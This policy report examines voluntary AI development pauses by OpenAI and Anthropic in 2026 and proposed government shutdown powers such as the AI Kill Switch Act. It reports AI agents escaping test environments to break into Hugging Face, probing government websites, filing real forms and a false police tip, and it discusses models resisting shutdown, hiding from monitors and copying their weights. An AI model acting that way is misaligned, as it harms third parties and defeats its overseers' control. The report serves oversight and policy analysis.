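- avoidance and denial

The additions made up 37 to 42 per cent of all labels, depending on the collection, and more than three-quarters of the classified entries had at least one. Popchanovska and colleagues separate denial from measures that reduce risk because denial can prolong the harm by withholding information that regulators and courts need.

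The taxonomy records only what the press reported, so it doesn't show whether a company did what it announced or whether the measure helped. Regulators therefore can't use a count of responses to judge whether a rollback works better than a delayed release. The best evidence on the expensive options comes from the few companies that have tried them.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily held back their own work at least seven times between July and November. In June, by contrast, the US Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

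| Announced | Measure | Trigger | Length and condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI halts model development | Break-in at Hugging Face | – |
| 7 August | OpenAI stops some internal work on its Astra model | Tests that could not rule out "critical" hacking ability | Open-ended; work must meet new security controls |
| 26 September | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models | Its agents' behaviour on US government websites | Open-ended; until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
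| 28 September | OpenAI delays the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns among its researchers | Until the model meets OpenAI's own standard |
| 9 October | Anthropic cuts live internet access in all internal evaluations | Claude's unintended actions on real websites | – |
| 30 November | Anthropic halts general release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse fall below its standard | Open-ended; until the filters improve |
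| 30 November | Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November to January; longer if progress on safety is unsatisfactory |

OpenAI took the August measure in response to a test result. "Critical" is the highest danger level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling risky models. According to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on tough targets given only a general goal. Every earlier OpenAI model had been a level lower. OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and monitored every run in which the model acted as an agent. It stopped only the Astra work that did not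 meet these controls.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was critical and described stronger safeguards for releasing it. OpenAI went from suspecting the highest level of danger to confirming it and preparing for release in 25 days. Under its framework, a critical rating is a reason for tighter security but doesn't by itself stop a model from going on sale.

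When OpenAI paused training in September, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Its agents' behaviour on the government websites dated from the summer, which suggests that OpenAI ended its July halt before it knew everything its agents had been doing, but doesn't prove that the safeguards it added after July had failed.

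Two days later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that keeps trying, but such persistence also makes it more likely to look for a way around a restriction. The delay was fairly short, since by 17 November the independent tester Artificial Analysis was already ranking a released successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

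Anthropic announced its October restriction in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, the report that disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip. A model without internet access can't submit a real form by mistake, so the restriction addresses this kind of failure directly and takes little effort. It is weaker against a model that tries to get internet access anyway, as OpenAI's did before reaching Hugging Face.

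In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to pretraining, the initial stage of training, for a model that doesn't exist yet. It also halted the general release of new frontier models, with no end date, because its misuse classifiers, which are meant to catch people using a model for harm, weren't good enough for more capable models. Press coverage tended to merge the two measures. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), for example, describes a six-week delay to a model's public release. Anthropic had also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

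Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the pretraining delay would give the company time to improve the alignment of its next model and protect the model's weights from theft. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work in recent months and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following.

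### What six weeks of delay buys

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He reasoned that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than a year. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On that estimate, Anthropic now makes about as much progress on such tasks in six weeks as it made in twelve in 2025.

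The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to produce a far smaller estimate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the group estimates the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is so small largely because Anthropic is delaying one training run while continuing the rest of its research.

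These two assessments are hard to reconcile. Either other research makes up for almost all of the lost time and Anthropic is giving up less of its lead than Amodei implies, or Anthropic is falling six weeks behind where it would have been and the forecasters' model leaves something out. There is little reason to trust the model's exact output, since it simulates a process that nobody has yet observed. But the reasoning behind it is sound, and a delay that lets research continue should postpone danger by less than the length of the delay.

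The same reasoning supports another measure Amodei announced. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The policy is an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the 14-day policy while AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies again with each new model.

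In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but his own proposal would add about a third of a year.

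Some critics consider Amodei's offer to slow down almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei proposes slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

### Pausing alone and pacing together

A company that pauses alone can lose its lead to rivals that don't. It also forgoes revenue from any model it holds back, and its investors may object. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about investors. Its shares had begun trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. The price had dipped below the $83 offer price in the week before the announcement, according to Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026).

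On the day Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose 15.9 per cent, to $106.45. Investors may have valued the caution, or they may have agreed with the forecasters that the delay would cost very little. Either way, the usual claim that shareholders will never tolerate a pause needs some qualification. A year-long pause in which competitors took Anthropic's customers would be a much harder test of their tolerance.

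Rivals are the more serious obstacle. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post used illustrative numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if someone else does, then Anthropic makes a good outcome less likely by dropping out. The arithmetic is correct, but every company can believe it is the careful one, and no company will stop if they all believe this.

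Pacing the frontier is Amodei's proposed way out. The phrase comes from his September essay, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he restates its three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators, working inside the company, roughly the access that employees have.
- Democratic governments and the industry jointly control how fast AI advances.
- The United States seeks safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

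The second essay outlines legislation based on this. All frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing, host embedded evaluators, and observe a waiting period before using a new model to improve its successors. The fifth principle is to pace AI development, and Amodei considers two methods. The government could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could block the training and deployment of models above certain capability levels until safety has caught up. He prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to develop better safeguards. Lifland prefers the first, and doubts that anyone can yet judge reliably whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

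Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that AI can be built safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. They disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. The American lead over China could allow a slowdown of a few months, but by Amodei's figures it is too short for the extra year or two he wrote about in September. Lifland thinks safety will take many years, which a domestic agreement can't provide.

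OpenAI has endorsed the general idea of pacing AI development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that companies may need to slow down as monitoring becomes less reliable and AI automates more research (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes pacing as collective action among the leading developers, combined with government measures that change their incentives and help them monitor one another. OpenAI promises concrete proposals later.

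The two companies agree that they should slow down together, but as of early December each has paused only on its own terms. The White House has given them little help. In late September, as OpenAI was pausing its training, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Whether voluntary pauses work

The best argument for voluntary pauses is speed. OpenAI stopped training within a day of disclosing its agents' behaviour on government websites, whereas California's law allows 15 days just to report most critical incidents. A developer also knows which system failed and can stop only that one. In the GPT-6.1 delay, a company held back a product after its own researchers raised concerns, which is how internal safety checks are supposed to work.

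Pauses can also influence competitors, which Amodei calls the Race to the Top. In his second essay, he writes that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this view, but it has some outside support. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, the White House accord with the industry recommended similar steps for everyone. The 14-day wait could spread in the same way. Lifland wants much more, but still sees value in a company practising the technique.

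The main weakness of a voluntary pause is that the company decides when it starts, what it covers and when it ends. Only OpenAI can judge whether it has met its condition of being "confident that we have additional safeguards". Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell. Someone replied that an employee would expose such a public deception, which is plausible for an outright lie but less so for a pause that happens to suit the schedule. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions if the company let them see its training plans and publish their findings.

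Pressure also affects which measures a company chooses. Anthropic says that no incident prompted the November delay, and no evidence contradicts this. But the company was under heavy criticism at the time. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its market debut, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, as Nolan reports. If criticism helps produce pauses, they may become rarer when public attention moves on, regardless of how large the risk is.

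Some of the people who build these systems doubt that current measures are enough. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

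The staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, which is the purpose of Anthropic's halt to general release. It would do much less about loss of control, because most of the 2026 intrusions involved models still in testing, before customers could use them. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Limits on what a model may do inside the company, such as OpenAI's August controls on Astra, address loss of control more directly, but they are the hardest measures for outsiders to check.

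## Government powers to restrict or shut down a model

A shutdown order is a legal command by a state to suspend, withdraw or switch off a model. Governments issued at least two such orders before anyone disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, one in Italy in 2023 and one in the United States in June 2026. Neither relied on an AI safety law. After the break-in, American politicians proposed several powers designed specifically for shutting down models. The incidents had made such powers easier to propose and defend, but none of the proposals had become law by early December.

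### Orders under older laws

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the measure as a temporary block on access to the company's new models.

Export controls are meant to keep foreigners from getting sensitive goods and technology. The Commerce Department's authority to impose them comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which doesn't require the department to find that a product is unsafe. The act also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on public consultation and court review. A ban on foreign access can cut off Americans too, because a company that serves the same model to customers everywhere can't easily tell which of them are foreign nationals.

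The June order came more than a month before the first of the summer's disclosures, so they can't have triggered it. A more likely cause is alarm at what Anthropic's models could do. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. For months before that, the Trump administration had dismissed national security risks from AI and concentrated on overriding state safety laws. If alarm about Mythos explains the order, the government took its most forceful step against an AI developer because of what a model could do, without waiting for an incident.

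The order also undercut a policy less than two weeks old. At the start of June, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But companies had good reason to volunteer after seeing a rival lose its best models, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so it is hard for outsiders to know what would lead the government to order another restriction.

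On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other users' conversations and, in some cases, their payment details. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, using its power under EU privacy law to impose a temporary ban. It also objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy. In April the authority listed the changes it required, and ChatGPT returned on the 28th with clearer privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

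The authority could act within ten days, a very short lag, because it already had the power and the leak gave it a concrete reason to act on concerns that went well beyond the leak. Acting as quickly would be hard after a control incident, in which an agent defeats its operator's limits without anyone instructing it to. Privacy law applies only if the system handles personal data, and export controls apply only if there is something to keep from foreigners. Some of the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so withdrawing a product from customers wouldn't have stopped them.

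### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request safety measures if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider and can make any commitments the provider offers binding.

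The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model took effect on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI identified its models as the intruders in the Hugging Face break-in. EU legislators had set the date two years earlier, so the timing was a coincidence. The Commission doesn't appear to have used the power yet. The closest to a test of it is the AI Office's investigation of OpenAI after the break-in.

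Article 93 fits the 2026 incidents poorly. It concerns models on the European market, and the AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches that market. The Commission could keep a dangerous model from European customers, but it would have trouble stopping a prototype a company was still testing on its own computers in California.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

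Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to give the US government a shutdown power. They had written it before the news broke, and a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face reported an attack. This is close to what Kingdon's model predicts, because the sponsors already had a solution and the incident gave them a problem to attach it to. Lieu cited the OpenAI case as a reason for urgency, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (2026).

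The bill would require developers to keep the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Washington non-profit Alliance for Secure AI, argued in Computer Weekly that no law currently guarantees that companies can do this. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would have to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential services to an earlier version.

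Only large companies would have to comply. A company would be covered only if it offers the model to others through a hosted service or a similar channel and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The model must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. A company that only publishes a model's weights for download might not be covered, because it hosts nothing. The department would have to update these definitions every year and could close this gap when it does.

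The Secretary of Homeland Security could give an order after any of four kinds of "covered incident":

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something that its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- A model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
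- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by loosening its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights.

Only the second requires any harm. On paper this makes the bill far more sensitive than California's reporting law, which OpenAI's break-in didn't trigger.

Yet the bill might not cover that break-in either, because all four triggers apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the episode stopped being red-teaming once the agents got out. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could plausibly argue that the whole episode was a test. Companies could make the same argument about the intrusions that Anthropic, Meta and Google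 disclosed.

Testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, and the exclusion sensibly aims to keep developers from losing a product when such a test succeeds. An exclusion limited to behaviour that stays inside the test environment would achieve this just as well. The sponsors' broader wording is understandable, because they drafted the bill before they knew what had happened.

Acting through the director of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, the Secretary would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident had occurred. The Secretary could then order any action proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check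 compliance through audits or inspections and report to Congress.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a company that lost its appeals would depend on the department to lift the order.

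Fines would run to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger fine is about 15 times what the smallest company covered earns from the model each day. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to defy an order for some time. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which might deter such a company more than the fine.

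On 6 August Lieu said that Congress had to pass the bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). By then Anthropic and Meta had disclosed intrusions of their own. The bill hadn't become law by early December, and it will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The same deadline applies to every other federal bill discussed here.

### Competing proposals

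Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a broader bill on the same day as Lieu and Moran. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. This July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

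This would fill two gaps in the Kill Switch Act, because the government could act on a risk before any covered incident had occurred and could reach models still inside a laboratory. But the threshold is much higher, since the risk must be of an event with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would count only as evidence that the model might cause harm on that scale.

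The July version also had stronger protections for companies. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

One clause would have reduced the government's existing power by making these orders the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department couldn't have used export controls for that purpose again. A bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in the autumn drew a similar complaint. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the leaked draft would arguably make it legally harder than it already is to stop the release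 of a dangerous model. He also warns that it could close the policy window by forestalling stronger rules later.

The proposals of November and December go further than those of July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The bills are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require a licence for every advanced model before release. The table compares the Kill Switch Act with California's recommendations and the two House bills.

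| Proposal | Who could give the order | Grounds | Other main provisions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Developers must be able to shut models down | Introduced in the House; not law |
| California recommendations, 18 November | The state | An emergency | State safety standards, independent testing, power to cap AI that designs its own successors | Recommendations; not law |
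| SAFE AI Act, outline of 19 November | Commerce Secretary | Serious and immediate danger, or an unacceptably dangerous release | Federal safety standards, government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended actions | Discussion draft; sponsors from both parties |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | A dangerous model | Checks by independent organisations; no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill; Obernolte no longer a formal sponsor |

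Of these, the SAFE AI Act would give the government the most control over how models are made. Hashim and colleagues explain that the act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models grow in capability and require a minimum of human oversight. The center could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. The act's emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take 18 months to come into force. If Congress passed it in spring 2027, companies would have until late 2028 to comply with most of it.

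The bills also differ from earlier drafts in how they treat state laws. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have overridden some state AI laws (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including incident reporting. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with a similar override. Companies had wanted a single national rule, and the earlier drafts paired one with a federal shutdown power. By December, none of the three main federal bills offered that trade, because none would override stronger state laws.

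### What the incidents changed

Much of this legislation was under way before July, so the incidents can't have caused it. A 2025 bill in Congress already covered "loss-of-control scenarios" and AI scheming, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Trump's executive order, the Obernolte and Trahan draft and a proposed federal framework from OpenAI all appeared in the first week of June.

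The incidents seem to have made people take the proposals more seriously. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, AI oversight was somewhere between a "fringe issue" and a "bargaining chip" a week before the bill was introduced. The post also notes that the bill showed seven weeks of work and was not written in a weekend panic. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, sought to add language on containing models because of the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

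In September, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, joined a coalition that told Senate leaders that binding federal standards were needed because of the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts. The same day, Trahan and Beyer led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). When the SAFE AI Act's sponsors released an outline of the bill in November, Jacobs complained that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of tests and hacked others (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

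Politicians cite whatever is in the news, so these statements are weaker evidence than the content of the bills. The later bills focus more on models inside companies and on those models' effects on third parties, as one would expect if the incidents mattered. Democratic gains in the November elections could partly explain why the later bills are stronger, but would not obviously explain that focus.

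California offers a cleaner comparison because the same governor faced a similar question twice. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to fully shut down any model that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems could do. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* describes the veto as widely seen as a move to protect OpenAI.

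In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans and asked how the state could require a "kill switch" for dangerous models. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links the order to alarm over rogue AI and notes that it revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed. That bill would have required developers to maintain a shutdown capability. The recommendations that resulted from Newsom's order, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), go further by proposing that the state itself could order an immediate shutdown. The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

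The incidents are the obvious explanation for the reversal, but there are at least three others.

Newsom is a likely presidential candidate for 2028, and a stand against AI companies may win votes. Hashim and colleagues report a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Newsom's announcement attacked Trump by name for leaving regulation to the companies. But people were already discussing Newsom as a future candidate when he vetoed the bill in 2024. Ambition can explain his reversal only if the popular position changed between the veto and the announcement, and the incidents are one possible cause of such a change.

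Industry leaders had also changed their position. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but by September 2026 its chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive were both discussing a slowdown. A governor worried about driving AI companies out of California therefore had less reason to fear regulating them. If Gizmodo's account of the veto is right, this explanation deserves a lot of weight. It isn't fully separate from the incidents, though, because OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in when it explained why it was slowing some of its work.

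Newsom had also begun regulating AI well before the summer. In 2025 he signed SB 53, the state's reporting law, which also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Gradual tightening could eventually have led to shutdown powers without any break-in, but other states' laws give some reason to doubt this. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three were among the laws that the July FRONTIER Act aimed to displace, so they took shape before the summer's disclosures, whereas California's proposal for a state shutdown power came afterwards.

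The incidents probably explain when Newsom acted and why he chose shutdown powers, since a governor interested only in votes could have focused on jobs or children. His ambition and the softening of industry opposition made the choice easier. This is one governor's decision, with no comparison case, and he hasn't yet had to give anything up for it. The recommendations need legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to decide whether to sign it.

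### Objections to a shutdown power

Critics say the proposed triggers are too vague. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that the November proposals assume somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe. A company needs to know what evidence would lead to an order and who may give it. The Kill Switch Act's trigger is particularly loose because it refers to a goal that the developer or operator "didn't intend". Customers' coding agents cheat on tasks fairly often, and an official who read the bill literally could call each case a loss of control.

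Supporters of the Kill Switch Act can answer that it requires a proportionate response, so a coding agent that cheats wouldn't justify a shutdown. Numerical thresholds would be clearer, but an emergency power loses most of its value if it can't be used until 10 people have died. It would be better to list observable events that come before the harm, such as a model disabling its monitor or copying its weights. The bill already names some of these as examples, and its sponsors could make them the criteria for using the power and drop the general language about goals.

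A second worry is that a government might abuse the power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* observes that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. An official could threaten a company that had criticised the president, or keep a company's model offline to help a competitor. Under the Kill Switch Act, the order would take effect before any judge reviewed it, and the company could lose its customers even if a court later overturned the shutdown.

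The July FRONTIER Act would reduce this danger by making orders expire and requiring the government to prove its case at a hearing. Opponents of any new power also have to consider the power the government already has. In June the Commerce Department took two models off the market under a law that gives companies little recourse in court. A statute with stated grounds, deadlines and judicial review could protect developers better if it replaced that law as the way to restrict models. The Kill Switch Act wouldn't replace it, because the Act has no clause making its procedure the only one, so an administration could use whichever law suited it.

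The most influential objection in Washington is competition with China. TechSpot reports that the Trump administration has warned that overly restrictive rules could weaken America's position, while supporters of the Kill Switch Act reply that increasingly autonomous systems need enforceable safeguards rather than voluntary promises. The administration weakened its own case against emergency orders by keeping two of the country's best models off the market for 19 days, which suggests it doesn't think a short suspension would help China much.

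The objection is stronger against permanent controls than against emergency orders. A licence for every new model, as in the MONITOR Act, or a limit on how fast capabilities may grow, as in the SAFE AI Act, would slow American companies all the time, including those whose models had caused no harm. Whether that is worth it depends on how large the danger is and whether China would accept similar limits. The case for an emergency order depends less on China, because switching off a model that is breaking into other companies' computers stops that model's attacks even if a Chinese competitor keeps working.

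## What a shutdown order can and cannot stop

A shutdown order can stop a model only on computers that its recipients control. Anthropic could obey the Commerce Department's June order because its customers had no copies of the models. The same order would have little effect on a model whose weights have been published, because other people can run their own copies.

| Where the model runs | Who must act | Main steps | Speed | What keeps running |
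|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control | The developer, with cloud and power companies as a backup | Cut off users, stop internal runs | Hours | Rival models with similar abilities; code that an agent has left on other computers |
| Anywhere, because the developer published the weights | Hosting sites, cloud companies, foreign governments | Remove the downloads, refuse to run the model | Probably days for large American companies; no clear end abroad | Copies that people have already downloaded |
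| On outside computers, without the developer's permission | Investigators, then the computers' owners, network operators and foreign governments | Find the copies, stop the servers, block their traffic | Depends on how long the search takes | Any copy that nobody has found |

### A model on its developer's servers

The June order shows how quickly a shutdown can take effect. Anthropic received it at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By 10:36 that evening, AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that both models were down, so the shutdown took about five hours at most. Quick Heal's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The order applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees,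 but the company couldn't tell them apart from other users, so it cut off everyone.

The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are versions of one underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable to the public three days earlier with strong safeguards, and had given Mythos, which has fewer, to a small group of security partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order removed a product while the ability that had alarmed the government remained available in other companies' models.

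Restoring access to the models took longer than cutting it off. Some American organisations regained Mythos after the government approved it on 26 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Anthropic had to restore access separately through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The company lost 19 days of sales but kept the weights, which probably helps explain why it immediately complied with an order it publicly opposed. An order to delete a model permanently would be a harder test of compliance.

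Cutting off customers doesn't stop a model that is still inside the company, where most of the 2026 intrusions began. The developer has to stop those runs itself. If it couldn't or wouldn't, the government could turn to the cloud company that owns the servers or have the power cut. Either step would stop an agent from making further decisions, but it wouldn't undo what the agent had already done. An order to OpenAI, for example, would not have cleaned the servers its agents had taken over at Hugging Face.

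### A model that anyone can download

Even supporters of open weights accept that developers can't recall them. An August letter defending open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), concedes that they are "beyond the original developer's control" after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can get around the built-in safeguards and that current rules aren't equipped for either problem. A company that serves its own model can watch for misuse and withdraw access. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* notes that the company loses those powers when the weights become public.

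An opinion piece in Tech Policy Press argues that a ban could still work fairly well. Bad actors would have to download the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run the model on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and these companies are all subject to American law. An outlawed model would end up on the dark web, where few ordinary businesses would look for it. The piece acknowledges that facilities and users outside US jurisdiction would be hard to reach.

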